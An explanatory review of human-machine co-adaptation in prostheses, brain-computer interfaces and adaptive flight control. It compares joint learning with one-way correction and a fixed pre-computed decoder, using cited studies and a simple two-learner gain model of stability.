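# Human-AI co-adaptation: does joint learning give more stable performance than one-way correction?

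## Joint learning, one-way correction and what stable performance means

In human-AI co-adaptation, or joint learning, a person and a learning machine each change their behaviour in response to the other while they work on a shared task. It occurs in prosthetic hands that respond to muscle signals, brain-computer interfaces, robots that share work with people and software that advises on decisions. The two main alternatives are to correct the machine from outside whenever it errs, without accounting for the person's own learning, or to build the machine once and let the person do all the learning. People who favour joint learning expect it to make performance more stable. However, each learner must adapt to a partner that is also changing, which could make performance less stable.

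A powered prosthetic hand is a convenient example. Electrodes on the forearm pick up the electrical activity of the remaining muscles, and a program called a decoder turns that activity into hand movements. The wearer's part, turning an intention into a pattern of muscle contractions, is called the encoder. In one common design, the decoder is a weighted sum, ŷ = Wᵀx, where x lists the signal strengths at the electrodes, W is a table of weights and ŷ is the movement command. During calibration, the wearer follows a cue on a screen, and the software picks the weights that bring the commands closest to the cue.

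Sweat, tired muscles, a shifted electrode or a new arm position then alter the signals, so the weights no longer fit them. In *Stable myoelectric control of a hand prosthesis using non-linear incremental learning*, Gijsberts, Bohra and colleagues (2014) describe the standard remedy as retraining the decoder from scratch at regular intervals, and propose occasional updates from a modest amount of new data instead. In *Simultaneous assessment and training of an upper-limb amputee using incremental machine-learning-based myocontrol*, Nowak, Bongers and colleagues (2023) followed one amputee who trained with this kind of incremental decoder. The wearer also learns. Someone who finds that a firmer contraction opens the hand more reliably will keep contracting firmly, and the next update then fits the weights to signals that the wearer has already changed to suit the old weights.

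### Four arrangements

Whether the person adapts and whether the machine adapts are separate questions, so a pair can be in any of four arrangements.

| | The machine stays as it is | The machine changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The person does not adapt** | Nobody adapts: a calibrated decoder in its first minutes of use | Only the machine adapts: one-way correction in its pure form |
| **The person adapts** | Only the person adapts: a fixed machine that the user learns to handle | Both adapt: co-adaptation |

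Researchers on brain-computer interfaces have long used a similar division. The review *Data-Driven Transducer Design and Identification for Internally-Paced Motor Brain Computer Interfaces* treats decoder adaptation and user adaptation as two ways to closely match what the device does to what the user intends, and designers may rely on either or both.

In one-way correction, a designer, a supervisor or a set of labelled errors changes the machine, and nobody models or uses the person's own learning. The pure form, in which the person does not change, is hard to find outside recordings. One reason, given in *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* (the body-machine interface study), is that a decoder performs differently in live use than in calibration, and this mismatch triggers neural adaptation as the user tries to compensate for the decoder's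 poor initial performance. In *Effect of User Practice on Prosthetic Finger Control*, Krasoulis, Vijayakumar and Nazarpour (2019) gave ten able-bodied people and two amputees a decoder for individual fingers that was meant to be intuitive, and their control still improved with practice. Much of what is called one-way correction is therefore joint learning in which nobody tracks the person's learning.

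A detail of the procedure can determine whether a method counts as joint learning or one-way correction. In *Directional Forgetting for Stable Co-Adaptation in Myoelectric Control*, Yeung, Farina and Vujaklija (2019) had five able-bodied beginners steer a cursor using sixteen electrodes on the forearm. If a participant had not reached a target within five seconds, the software began adjusting the weights to move the cursor towards it, and stopped when the cursor arrived or the ten seconds allowed for the target ran out. This counts as joint learning because every new data point comes from a person who is watching the cursor and already reacting to the last change. The update rule itself resembles correction by labelled errors, since it contains no model of the person and treats the target's position as the right answer. Yeung and colleagues describe an important flaw in the method: the software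 labels any muscle activity as an attempt to reach the target, so when a user tries a new contraction to see what happens, the decoder learns it as a command.

### Five senses of "stable"

Gijsberts and Yeung both use the word "stable" in their titles, but with different meanings. Gijsberts and colleagues mean that control lasts while the muscle signals change. Yeung and colleagues mean chiefly that the decoder does not fail badly when the designer somewhat changes how quickly it forgets old data. A human-AI pair can be stable in at least five ways, and may be stable in only one of them.

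Convergence, the sense closest to the mathematics, means that both parties' changes shrink until their behaviour settles. To check for it, an experimenter needs to record changes on both sides, for example how much the decoder's weights change from one session to the next and how much the person's signals change for the same intended movement. Yeung's team compared weights by taking dot products between the rows of the old table and the new one, so that 1 meant no change and 0 a completely different direction. They compared each adapted decoder with the original, but comparing successive versions in the same way would show whether the decoder was settling. A flat performance score is weaker evidence, since the two parties can keep changing in ways that cancel out. A pair may also settle on a poor way of working, and with some learning rates (the size of the correction that a learner makes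 to a given error) it never settles.

Most people would probably take steady performance to mean small variation over time. The natural measure is the standard deviation of one pair's scores across sessions, taken around the learning curve or after early improvement has levelled off, because otherwise rapid improvement counts as instability. A published spread may measure something else. The plus-or-minus figures that Yeung's team give for completed targets describe differences between five people, each measured once per setting, so they don't show how much one person's performance varies from day to day.

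To measure retention, the experimenter compares the last score of one session with the first score of the next, before anyone recalibrates the machine, and reports the time between sessions. Retention requires that the person keeps the skill and that the machine's weights still fit the new day's signals, and either can fail without the other. Experiments completed in one sitting, such as Yeung's, in which participants did all their runs consecutively, cannot measure retention.

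Hahne, Markovic and Farina (2017), in *User adaptation in Myoelectric Man-Machine Interfaces*, tested recovery from a disturbance by adding noise to one of eight electrode channels while people held a cursor on a target. The decoder was fixed, so any recovery had to come from the user. Ten able-bodied people and one amputee used both a regression decoder, which moves the cursor continuously in any direction, and a classifier, which sorts the signals into a short list of movements. Error was measured as distance, in units of the radius that corresponded to a person's strongest contraction. With regression, the able-bodied group's average error rose from 0.05 to a peak of 0.19 about one second after the noise began. Ten seconds after the onset it had fallen to 0.08, which was not significantly above the starting level. With the classifier, the error rose from 0.12 to 0.49 and stayed high. When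 the noise grew gradually, people kept the extra error under 0.3 for 9.5 seconds with regression and 3.5 seconds with the classifier.

Hahne's explanation is that continuous feedback lets the user feel each small correction working, whereas a classifier shows no progress until the signals cross a boundary between classes. Even with regression, the amputee recovered only partly (0.07 before the noise, 0.18 at the end), and one person is too few to say why. A useful report on recovery gives the peak error, the time taken to return to normal and any error that remains. Johnson, Kording and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptation to random and systematic errors*, measured how much people adjusted from one trial to the next after random perturbations and after their own errors.

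The last sense, transfer, is how well performance holds up when the person gets another machine or the machine gets another user. It is measured by the drop in score in the new pair's first session and the number of sessions the pair needs to recover. Transfer may hardly matter for a prosthesis that one person wears for years, but on a factory floor where workers change shifts, it could matter more than the average score.

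### What a fair comparison needs

A study that calibrates a decoder, lets the person and the decoder adapt for an hour and reports a higher score at the end has shown that something improved. It has not shown what. The direct way to find out is to run all four arrangements and compare the scores S, which also yields a measure of whether the two learners help each other:

I = S(both) − S(person only) − S(machine only) + S(nobody)

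If I is positive, joint learning gives more than the sum of the two separate gains; if it is negative, the learners duplicate or obstruct each other's work. Two of the four terms require a person who does not learn, so in practice experimenters have to approximate them.

*The LET Procedure for Prosthetic Myocontrol* illustrates the difficulty. Its subjects were probably adapting their signals to what the task required, but the researchers could not tell how much this helped. Freezing one learner at a time solves this problem. Yeung's team froze the machine. After each round of joint practice, they switched off the decoder's updates, tested the adapted decoder on sixteen targets and then restored the original. The final run also used the original decoder, so any improvement in that run came from the user.

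Participants reached 51 per cent of the targets at the start. At the end they reached 74 per cent with the same decoder and 85 per cent with the best of the adapted decoders, so 23 of the 34 percentage points gained were available without any change to the machine. Three of the five adaptive settings gave 63, 64 and 70 per cent, which would have looked successful against the opening 51 per cent but were worse than giving practised users the old decoder. These results are uncertain because there were only five participants and no significance test on this measure. The user-only run also always came last, after the most practice, which favours it. Part of that practice was with decoders that were themselves adapting, so the run does not show what users would have learned with a fixed machine alone.

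Human adaptation can't be switched off in live use, but testing decoders on recorded signals approximates performance without it. Hahne and colleagues took signals recorded without disturbance, added the same noise to them afterwards and fed them to both decoders. The extra error under sudden noise was 0.43 for the classifier and 0.33 for regression, a difference that was not statistically significant, whereas regression had a large advantage in live use. Recordings are therefore useful for isolating the machine's contribution, but they predict the joint performance of person and machine poorly. Another approximation is to test the trained machine with a new user for a few trials, before that user has learned much.

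Swapping partners tests transfer directly. The clearest example is the cross-play matrix in *NestRL* (2026), which compares each agent's success with its original partner to its success with the other agents' partners. The experimenters trained nine software agents, each with its own partner, in separate runs of a cooperative cooking task, and then paired agents from different runs. Scores dropped sharply in the new pairs. Some pairs failed even though both agents had settled on the same recipe, so the choice of dish does not explain those failures. All the partners in the matrix were programs. An equivalent test with people would give each participant a machine that somebody else had trained, and would include a machine that never adapted, to control for the unfamiliarity of a new device.

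When the person and the machine could each do the task alone, the comparison also needs the score of the better one working alone. Beating that score is called complementarity, and meta-analyses find that human-AI teams on average do not achieve it. This baseline does not apply to a prosthesis, because neither the wearer nor the decoder can move the hand without the other, but for a doctor using a diagnostic program it shows whether the teamwork was worthwhile. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, a review of the field by Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), includes the baseline in its minimum requirements for a benchmark of adapting teams: repeated episodes with the same partners, a comparison with the better member alone at every episode, and a record of how people's reliance on the machine develops over time, rather than a single measurement at the end.

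An example with invented numbers combines these requirements. People and robots sort parts, and the score is the number sorted correctly out of 100. In one group, each person and robot learn from each other, while in the other, engineers correct all the robots against the same labelled errors. After four sessions, each person switches to a robot that has worked with someone else.

| Invented scores | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Mean | First session with another robot |
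|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint learning | 60 | 76 | 86 | 90 | 78 | 55 |
| One-way correction | 62 | 70 | 74 | 74 | 70 | 72 |

Joint learning scores eight points higher on average, but its teams drop 35 points when partners change, against 2 for one-way correction. The re-paired joint teams do worse than they did as beginners, because both person and robot bring habits that suited their former partners. If these teams then score 76, 86 and 90 in their next three sessions, while the corrected robots' teams go from 72 to 74 and stay there, the better method depends on how often partners change. One-way correction averages higher when they change every three sessions (73.3 against 72.3), and joint learning averages higher when they change every four (76.8 against 73.5). If a robot could sort 85 parts alone, only sessions 3 and 4 of the joint group would have been worth a person's time.

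### How thin the evidence is

Few studies meet even half of these requirements, and inconsistent terminology makes them hard to find. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, surveyed the literature up to January 2024 and found that researchers use the prefix "co-" to mean both "collaborative" and "mutual", and sometimes treat "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" as the same thing. Of the 77 papers in their tables, 26 used the idea of mutual adaptation, 19 co-adaptation, 17 co-learning, 13 mutual learning and 9 co-evolution, with some papers using several. The reviewers also found one-sided systems among the papers that spoke of mutual learning or mutual adaptation, including a muscle-controlled prosthetic hand that recognised its user's motion patterns. Holter and El-Assady (2024), in *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, criticise the same inconsistency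 in the wider field, where researchers use "human-AI teaming" and "hybrid intelligence" interchangeably for systems with different characteristics.

Kumar and colleagues class 69 of 82 papers as two-way adaptation (their totals vary between 77 and 82). The share is high because they searched for joint-learning terms and selected for two-way learning. The 69 also include conceptual papers and simulations with no participants. The average sample was about 20 people up to 2019 and about 32 afterwards. Where papers reported accuracy, the reviewers often could not tell whether this referred to the team, a parameter or the algorithm.

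Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, examined 133 empirical studies of people working with relatively autonomous agents. Most of that work concerns roles, coordination and shared understanding within a team. The long-term improvement of teams remains, in their words, "significantly underexplored".

The most informative count comes from Moghaddam and Alipour, who coded 50 works by who adapted to whom. Both sides adapted in 7 works, only one side adapted in 20 (the machine in 8 and the person in 12), and neither adapted in 23. People learn from nearly any system they use, so those 23 are better read as designs too short to detect learning than as cases where users learned nothing. The 7 include a catalogue of interaction patterns and a theoretical account of how whole populations and AI shape each other, so they can't be counted as seven direct comparisons of joint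 and one-way adaptation. The reviewers aimed to cover the range of mechanisms, not every study, so the proportions may not hold for the field. Only 11 of the 50 works observed more than one episode of interaction, so at most 11 could have measured retention between sessions.

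## How two learners settle, oscillate or diverge

A model with only two changing numbers can produce most of what can happen when two learners adapt to each other. The person's gain, h, is how strong a signal the person produces for an intended movement of one unit. The machine's gain, m, is how far the machine moves for a signal of one unit. An intention to move one unit therefore produces a movement of hm units, and the error is e = 1 − hm. If h = 0.8 and m = 1, the movement falls short by a fifth, and either the person or the machine could correct this by raising their gain.

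Suppose that both learn by gradient descent: each changes its own gain in the direction that reduces the squared error, and changes it more where the error falls more steeply. Descending ½e² (the half only tidies the algebra) gives the two updates

h → h + a·e·m and m → m + b·e·h

where a is the person's learning rate and b the machine's. Multiplying the two new gains and subtracting the result from 1 gives the next error:

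next e = e × (1 − a·m² − b·h² − a·b·e·h·m)

The last term is negligible close to h = m = 1 because it contains the small number e, so the bracket becomes 1 − a − b. When both parties learn at once, each step multiplies the error by this factor. The factor is 1 − a if only the person learns and 1 − b if only the machine learns. If they take turns, the second party corrects the error left by the first, so a full round multiplies the error by (1 − a)(1 − b).

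If the factor is between 0 and 1, the error shrinks smoothly. If it is negative, the pair overshoots, so a movement that was too short becomes too long. The overshoot still shrinks as long as the factor is above −1, but below −1 the error grows with every correction.

### Correcting the same error twice

| Factor on the error, with a = b | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learner, per step | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
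| Both at once, per step | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Taking turns, per round of two steps | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

To first order, joint learning at a rate of 0.5 removes the error in one step, while a single learner only halves it. Starting from h = 0.8 and m = 1, the exact formula leaves an error of 0.028 after the joint step. At a rate of 1.2, a single learner does better. It overshoots slightly but converges. When both learn at once, each corrects 1.2 times the error without allowing for the other, so the combined correction is 2.4 times what is needed. Taking turns prevents this, because the second learner responds only to the error that remains.

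The factor of −1.4 applies close to the target. Further out, in the full equations, the swings stop growing. A pair that starts at h = m = 0.95 with both rates at 1.2 ends up alternating forever between movements of about 0.53 and 1.30 units. These average 0.92, so an experimenter who measured only mean movement size would think the pair was doing quite well. If both rates exceed 2, the swings can grow without limit.

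When both parties learn slowly, turn-taking reduces error more slowly than joint learning. At a learning rate of 0.1, two steps of joint learning leave 64 per cent of the error, while one round of turn-taking, which also takes two steps, leaves 81 per cent.

### Random disturbances

So far the pair has had one error to remove, but in use, new errors keep arriving as electrodes shift and muscles tire. If every step adds a new random error of the same typical size, the variance of the total error settles at 1/(1 − factor²) times the variance of the error added at each step. A smaller total variance means more stable performance, in the sense of less variation over time.

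At a learning rate of 0.1, the variance is 2.8 for two learners and 5.3 for one, so joint learning is much steadier. At a rate of 0.9, the variance is still 2.8 for two learners but only 1.0 for one. Two learners do equally badly at both rates because errors pile up when they learn slowly, and each correction creates a new error when they learn very fast. If both learn at the same rate, they are steadier than one learner at rates below two thirds and less steady at higher rates.

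Randomness can also enter through the feedback. If a flickering display makes both parties misread the error without changing the true error, every correction based on the misreading adds an error of its own. The variance of the true error is then s/(2 − s) times the variance of the misreadings, where s is the sum of the learners' rates. When each learner's rate is 0.1, this ratio is 0.05 with one learner and 0.11 with two. When each rate is 0.9, it is 0.8 with one and 9 with two. Slower learning always reduces this variance, and adding a second learner always increases it. Designers therefore need to know whether errors come from real changes in the signals or from noise in the feedback.

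All these numbers are illustrative, and 0.9 is not a setting on an actual device. A real user controls many muscles at once and does not follow a formula.

### A curve of equally good answers

Many combinations of h and m satisfy hm = 1. For example, a person who contracts firmly and uses an insensitive machine (h = 2, m = 0.5) performs exactly as well as one who contracts lightly and uses a sensitive machine (h = 0.5, m = 2). A pair's final values depend on its starting values and on how fast each party learns relative to the other. When the learning rates are small, b·h² − a·m² stays constant during learning, which determines the end point. Two parties that start at h = m = 0.5 and learn equally fast finish at h = m = 1. If the person learns five times as fast as the machine, they finish at about h = 1.34 and m = 0.75, because the faster learner changes more.

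Once a pair reaches the curve, nothing holds it at one point. The error is zero everywhere along the curve, so neither learner gets feedback to correct a slow drift in one direction. This drift can make the pair unstable. At a general point on the curve, the factor for joint learning is 1 − a·m² − b·h². With both rates at 0.5, the factor is 0 at h = m = 1, which is the best possible value, and the learners correct errors instantly. At h = 2 and m = 0.5, it is −1.125, and the same learners are unstable because a strong signal magnifies the effect of every change in the machine's gain.

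A penalty on effort removes the freedom to drift. If each party minimises the squared error plus λ times the square of its own gain, this penalises both strong contractions and large decoder weights, and the best compromise is a single even split with h = m. Its mirror image, in which both gains are negative, works equally well. The pair then stops short of the target, reaching hm = 1 − λ for a movement of one unit, because closing the remaining gap would add more to the effort penalty than it would take off the squared error.

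### Models of brain-computer interfaces

The published models are more detailed than this, and each makes its own assumption about how the person learns. *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* (Merel, Fox and colleagues, 2013) assumes an ideal learner. Its simulated user uses brain signals to follow a target moving through three-dimensional space. The decoder is a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines each new signal with a prediction from the previous position. The user and decoder take turns, each completely recalculating its settings to best respond to what the other currently does.

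This version has no learning rate, since each party makes its full correction in one step. In the gain model, the equivalent is for the machine to set m = 1/h, which corrects the error in one move. If both parties made their full correction at the same moment, a movement of 0.8 would become 1.25, then 0.8 again, and so on forever. Merel's simulated pairs avoid that by alternating, and their error fell quickly to a plateau.

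Pairs that started with different brain signals plateaued at different settings and somewhat different errors. Merel and colleagues suggest that the initial tuning of the recorded neurons may limit how good a real interface can become. They also had to penalize strong neural signals. Without the penalty, the solutions diverge, because the simulated user can always overcome the noise by sending a stronger signal, and the decoder responds by becoming less sensitive. In the gain model, the pair would keep moving along the curve indefinitely.

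In this model, a pair that has stopped changing is at a Nash equilibrium, where neither party has reason to change its behavior if the other doesn't. There may be several such equilibria. For rehabilitation robots, *Human Machine Co-Adaptation Model and Its Convergence Analysis* (2025) proposes conditions under which learning converges and a single optimal equilibrium exists, and illustrates them with numerical experiments.

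Real users and decoders cannot look up each other's settings, so Merel's team also simulated a version in which each party estimates them from recent observations. A "forgetting factor" sets how quickly each expects the other to change. They then gave the decoder a model of the user, so that it could adapt to the brain signals the user was likely to produce next. Across 20 simulations this anticipation improved the typical learning curve, and it seemed to help most when the simulated user expected the decoder to change a lot. Anticipating more than one step ahead was no better than anticipating one, and was sometimes worse than not anticipating at all. Merel and colleagues give no rule for matching learning rates. The closest they come is the link between the benefit of anticipation and how much change the user expects, and that comes from a simulated user who estimates and optimises better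 than a person would. A later paper, *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, argues that with the right fixed decoder only the user needs to learn.

*A mathematical model for the two-learners problem* (Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues, 2017) focuses on learning rates. It models the person and the machine as linear systems that share a single measure of loss, so their goals do not conflict. In simulation, some combinations of rates made the learners stall or get out of step with each other. Between these failures, they converged quickly across a broad range of medium machine rates, and the location of this range hardly depended on the person. Müller's team then had people control a cursor under distortion while the machine adapted. Medium machine rates again gave the best performance, as well as the best ratings.

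The third model treats adaptation as a game between two players with separate objectives. It first appeared in a 2021 conference paper, and *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) sets it out in full. The user multiplies the target position by E to produce a signal, and the decoder multiplies the signal by D to produce a cursor position. Each minimizes the squared distance between cursor and target plus λ times the square of its own settings. With one signal channel and a one-dimensional task, this is the gain model with an effort penalty, and the pair settles at the even split described above. Madduri also simulated ten channels with λ = 0.25, and the cursor approached three quarters of the distance to the target.

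Her result on learning rates suggests that the two parties do not need matching rates for stability. With λ = 0.5 and a target at distance 1, each update multiplies the error in a party's setting by 1 − 2α, where α is that party's learning rate. (The 2 appears because she does not halve the squared error, so a rate of α here corresponds to 2α in the gain model.) Each party converges if its own rate is between 0 and 1, whatever the other does. Convergence is fastest when both rates are 0.5; otherwise, the party whose rate is further from 0.5 slows the pair down.

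This independence is specific to λ = 0.5. At that value, the term for the remaining error cancels the term for the movement achieved, so neither party's change influences the other's next step. The pair also covers only half the distance to the target, which few users would accept. With λ = 0.1, the pair covers 90 per cent of the distance and the influence returns. If both learn at the same rate α, the factor that matters becomes 1 − 3.6α, and the stability limit on α falls from 1 to about 0.56. A rate of 0.7 would then be stable for either party alone but unstable for both together, as in the gain model.

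Madduri's main simulations confirm where a pair settles when both learn slowly, but they don't test learning near the limit, because their rates of 0.005 for the user and 0.0025 for the decoder were hundreds of times below it. Each party estimated the slope of its own cost by trying small random changes, without knowing the other's settings, which is more realistic than assuming that a person can calculate an exact gradient. Madduri notes that the model also simplifies learning by keeping the rates fixed and leaving out any learning that is faster or slower than its single step from one target to the next. In her later experiment with 14 people, the slower of two decoder learning rates gave better tracking.

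### Do the learning rates have to match?

Madduri, Burden and Orsborn (2023) write in their review of the field, *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control*, that designers must tune the decoder's learning rate to the user's for the system to converge. But Müller's team found a good range for the machine's learning rate that hardly depended on the user. The gain model can accommodate both findings.

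Near h = m = 1, joint learning converges when a + b is less than 2, so the machine's highest safe rate depends on the person's. A designer who knows only that the person's rate lies between 0 and 1 can still choose b = 0.5. Each step then multiplies the error by a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, so the error at least halves for any such person. No other value of b guarantees such a large reduction across that range. A machine with b = 1.2 would be stable with a slow learner but unstable with a fast one.

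In the gain model, the pair corrects errors fastest when the two learning rates add up to 1, so a person who learns at 0.8 needs a machine that learns at 0.2. The word "matching" is also misleading, then, if it suggests that the rates should be equal. Adding a learning machine makes correction faster than the person would manage alone only if the machine's rate, b, is less than 2(1 − a), where a is the person's rate. The limit is 1.6 for a person who learns at 0.2, but only 0.4 for a person who learns at 0.8. A decoder that suits a beginner may therefore adapt too quickly for the same user a month later, if practice has made that user faster at correcting errors.

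People do not learn at a single rate. Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn (2023), in *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, review experiments in which researchers deliberately altered the decoder. Subjects compensated within tens to hundreds of trials when the change amounted to a rotation, which they could counter by aiming elsewhere, but they needed several days when it required new patterns of joint activity among neurons. A decoder that adapts at a rate suited to the first kind of learning could be far too fast for the second. Motivation also matters, and Madduri and colleagues point out that modelers often assume that the user always wants to try.

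One way to avoid depending on the person's learning rate is to separate the timescales, so that one party finishes adapting before the other moves. If the machine stays fixed for ten trials and the person learns at a rate of 0.3, less than 3 per cent of the original error remains when the machine next adapts. The two are then taking turns, and they converge for any pair of rates that would each be stable alone.

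The machine can overcorrect if it learns from trials recorded before the person adapted. Suppose a session starts with movements a fifth too short, the person corrects this completely by the end, and the software then recalibrates on data from the first few minutes. The software will correct the same error again, and the next session will begin with movements that are too long. Retraining on the last trials, or giving more weight to recent ones, avoids most of this overcorrection.

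Who moves first and who follows affects where the pair settles as well as how fast. Madduri and colleagues note that the ratio of the two learning rates can determine which equilibrium the pair reaches. This matters when the person and the machine have different goals.

### Pilots and adaptive flight controllers

Pilots take time to react, and in the gain model even a short delay greatly lowers the highest safe learning rate. A single learner who reacts at once converges at any rate below 2. If the learner reacts to the error from one step earlier, the limit is 1, and with a delay of two steps it is about 0.62. At a rate of 0.8, a learner who reacts at once cuts the error to a fifth at each step. With one step of delay, the error swings across zero, and the swings shrink by only about 11 per cent a step.

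Many adaptive flight controllers use model reference adaptive control. Engineers specify a reference model, a mathematical description of how the aircraft should respond to a command, and the controller keeps adjusting itself so that the aircraft behaves like the model. This helps when the aircraft is damaged or its properties are uncertain. However, Yücelen, Yıldız and colleagues (2018) warn that in some applications such controllers can become unstable when a human is in the loop. One possible reason, based on the gain model, is that the pilot and controller both respond to the same deviation. By the time the pilot's correction arrives, the controller has changed how the aircraft responds, so the correction no longer fits.

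*Stability Analysis of Human–Adaptive Controller Interactions*, by the same group (Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues), represents the pilot by a linear model with a reaction delay and derives a stability limit from the properties of that model and of the reference model. If the combination satisfies the limit, the whole system is guaranteed to remain stable. Because the limit depends on the pilot's properties, testing the controller alone cannot establish its stability.

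The patent *Validating and computing stability limits of human-in-the-loop adaptive control systems* (Yucelen, Yildiz and Sipahi, 2020) turns the idea into a checking procedure. Engineers connect a model of the operator to the adaptive controller, compute the stability limit for a chosen operating parameter, and approve the controller only if the expected conditions lie within that limit. If a design fails, they may not need to change the controller itself. Demir (2017) studied whether a filter between the human model and the controller could remove the instability.

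The pilot in the stability analysis follows a fixed rule linking what the pilot sees to what the pilot does, and so reacts without learning. The analysis therefore covers one-way adaptation with a person in the loop, and its guarantee applies only while the real pilot behaves like the model. Real pilots adjust to their aircraft. Engineers have long described the result with the crossover model, in which pilots change their responses until pilot and aircraft together behave in much the same way whatever the aircraft. In *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, Tohidi and Yildiz (2020) modeled a pilot who makes this adjustment while the aircraft's properties are uncertain. They derived the model's learning rules from a method for proving the stability of systems with delays, and collected experimental data to validate it. Engineers can connect the model to different controllers and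 aircraft to test whether the combined system is stable.

In the simplest form of the crossover model, pilot and aircraft together correct the error at a rate of ω times the error the pilot saw τ seconds ago. ω is the product of the pilot's gain and the aircraft's, and the pilot keeps it constant, as the person does in the gain model. The pair is stable if ω × τ is less than π/2, so with a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds, ω must stay below about 5.2 per second. If a pilot has settled at 4 and a controller suddenly makes the aircraft a third more responsive, ω jumps to 5.3 and the oscillations grow until the pilot lowers their gain. If the controller makes the same change slowly enough for the pilot to keep pace, ω stays near 4.

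## Whether a well-chosen fixed machine does as well

The models in the previous section examine whether a person and a learning machine will settle. In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) question whether the machine needs to learn at all. If a computer can work out beforehand which encoder and decoder perform best together, engineers can install that decoder, keep it fixed and let the person learn the matching encoder. Joint learning could then do as well, but no better.

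### Choosing the best pair in advance

The argument starts with a score for every possible pair. The person intends a cursor position x and produces the signals y = Ax + noise, where A is the encoder. The decoder is again a Kalman filter, and its estimate of x is x̂ₜ = Fyₜ + Gx̂ₜ₋₁. A pair's loss is

L(A, F, G) = average squared error + λ × penalty on A

The penalty rules out infinitely strong signals, as in the 2013 simulations by Merel and colleagues. It also keeps the correlations between neurons close to those recorded during calibration, because experiments suggest that people struggle to produce activity that breaks these patterns.

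Let (A*, F*, G*) be the person-machine pair with the lowest loss. Joint learning moves through a series of pairs, none of which can have a lower loss than this one. If engineers install F* and G* and the person learns the best response to them, the pair reaches the same loss without the machine changing. The conclusion depends on the proof's assumptions and covers only adaptive decoders of the same type as the fixed one, so a fixed Kalman filter could still lose to an adaptive neural network. It also applies only to the error that remains once the person has finished learning, and doesn't cover how long learning takes or whether the skill lasts until the next day.

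To find the best pair, the computer repeats two steps until the loss stops falling. It holds the encoder constant and calculates the best decoder with standard formulas, then holds the decoder constant and improves the encoder by gradient descent. Co-adaptation works in much the same way, except that a real person improves the encoder, so Merel's team treat it as one search method among several. *A Human-Machine Joint Learning Framework to Boost Endogenous BCI Training* (2023) proposes another, in which the software guides the person towards brain signals that are easier to tell apart while the decoder learns to separate them, and both aim to reduce the same loss.

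An invented example with two signal channels shows how the search method can matter. The noise variance is 4 in one channel and 1 in the other, the intended positions have a variance of 1, and the decoder is a weighted sum of the two signals. The loss is the average squared error plus 0.04 times the sum of the squared signal strengths. The best combination of person and decoder uses only the cleaner channel and has an average squared error of 0.2. But if the person starts out using only the noisier channel, the best decoder for that person gives the cleaner channel no weight. The person then has no reason to try the cleaner channel, and the pair settles at an error of 0.4.

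If the person sends even 1 per cent as much signal through the clean channel as through the noisy one, joint learning finds the better solution. The ratio quadruples with every round of full adjustments, so the clean channel carries more signal after four rounds. A pre-computed decoder would read the clean channel from the start, but if the person used only the noisy channel, the cursor would not respond at first, and the person would have to do all the exploring.

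### A test with four people

Merel, Pianto and colleagues used a simulator to test their approach with four able-bodied people. A motion sensor tracked their movements, and software turned these into six channels of artificial neural activity with added noise. The participants steered a cursor left and right and had to hold it on each target for about a second. A target counted as missed after about 15 seconds.

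The experimenters designed three set-ups in which the obvious way to steer, moving both hands left or right, drove a noisy channel. The cleaner channels responded to the height of the right hand in the first set-up, the distance between the hands in the second and the height of each hand in the third. Each participant used two fixed decoders in every set-up. For the imitation decoder, the software fitted the weights to the participant's natural hand movements while they traced a moving target. For the pre-computed decoder, it calculated the best pair from a recording of free movement. Participants explored each decoder for a few minutes and then had about three minutes of testing.

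People nearly always reached targets faster with the pre-computed decoder. The exceptions were two participants in the second set-up who had mostly moved one hand while tracing. This changed the distance between their hands, so their imitation decoder already used the clean channel. People also learned the optimised decoder, at least approximately. The weights participants gave the channels correlated significantly with the ideal weights for whichever decoder they were using (p well below 0.01 in every case).

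Participants always used the imitation decoder first, which could have favoured the pre-computed one. To check this, the experimenters had two more people alternate between the decoders in the first set-up, and the pre-computed one still did better. There was weak evidence that these two people were still improving with it, so its advantage may be larger than it appeared after a few minutes of practice.

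The experiment shows that people can learn an optimised decoder and that it beats one fitted to their habits. However, both decoders were fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how either compares with an adaptive decoder, which might have started from the same habits and found the clean channels. The artificial signals were also designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions, and the cursor moved in only one dimension.

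### When a fixed machine is enough

A fixed machine does as well as joint learning can if five conditions hold.

| Condition | If it does not hold |
|---|---|
| The designer knows what the person is trying to do and how much effort they will accept | A wrong target hurts both methods; a wrong estimate of effort gives adaptation a small advantage |
| The designer knows which signals the person can learn to produce | Adaptation can help, but may settle for signals that are easy rather than good |
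| The computer can find the best pair, or come close | Joint learning faces the same search problem |
| The signals and noise stay as they were at calibration | The machine has to change, though not necessarily all the time |
| The person can find the matching signals in the time available | Adaptation can shorten the search |

Merel's team recognise that they may not know the person's objective or the limits on learning, and that the optimisation may be intractable. Their reply, that these problems affect co-adaptation just as much, is only partly right.

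If the software has the wrong target, it trains the decoder on wrong answers under either method, as when Yeung's software treated experimental contractions as commands. But refitting the decoder can reduce the error slightly when the designer has misjudged how much the person dislikes effort. Suppose that, in the two-channel example, effort bothers the person five times as much as the designer assumed. The person sends a weaker signal, and the error with the pre-computed decoder is 0.47. A decoder that keeps refitting itself to the signals it receives ends up with an error of 0.45, even though no one has specified how much the person dislikes effort.

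Designers could try to infer the objective from how people behave during use. Madduri's co-author Amy Orsborn told the University of Washington's electrical and computer engineering department that the design of co-adaptive interfaces was "always ad hoc" before the game-theoretic framework that Madduri tested. The experimenters estimated each user's encoder by regression over short windows of data and treated changes in the estimate as user adaptation. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, proves that different sequences of user behaviour can produce identical estimates.

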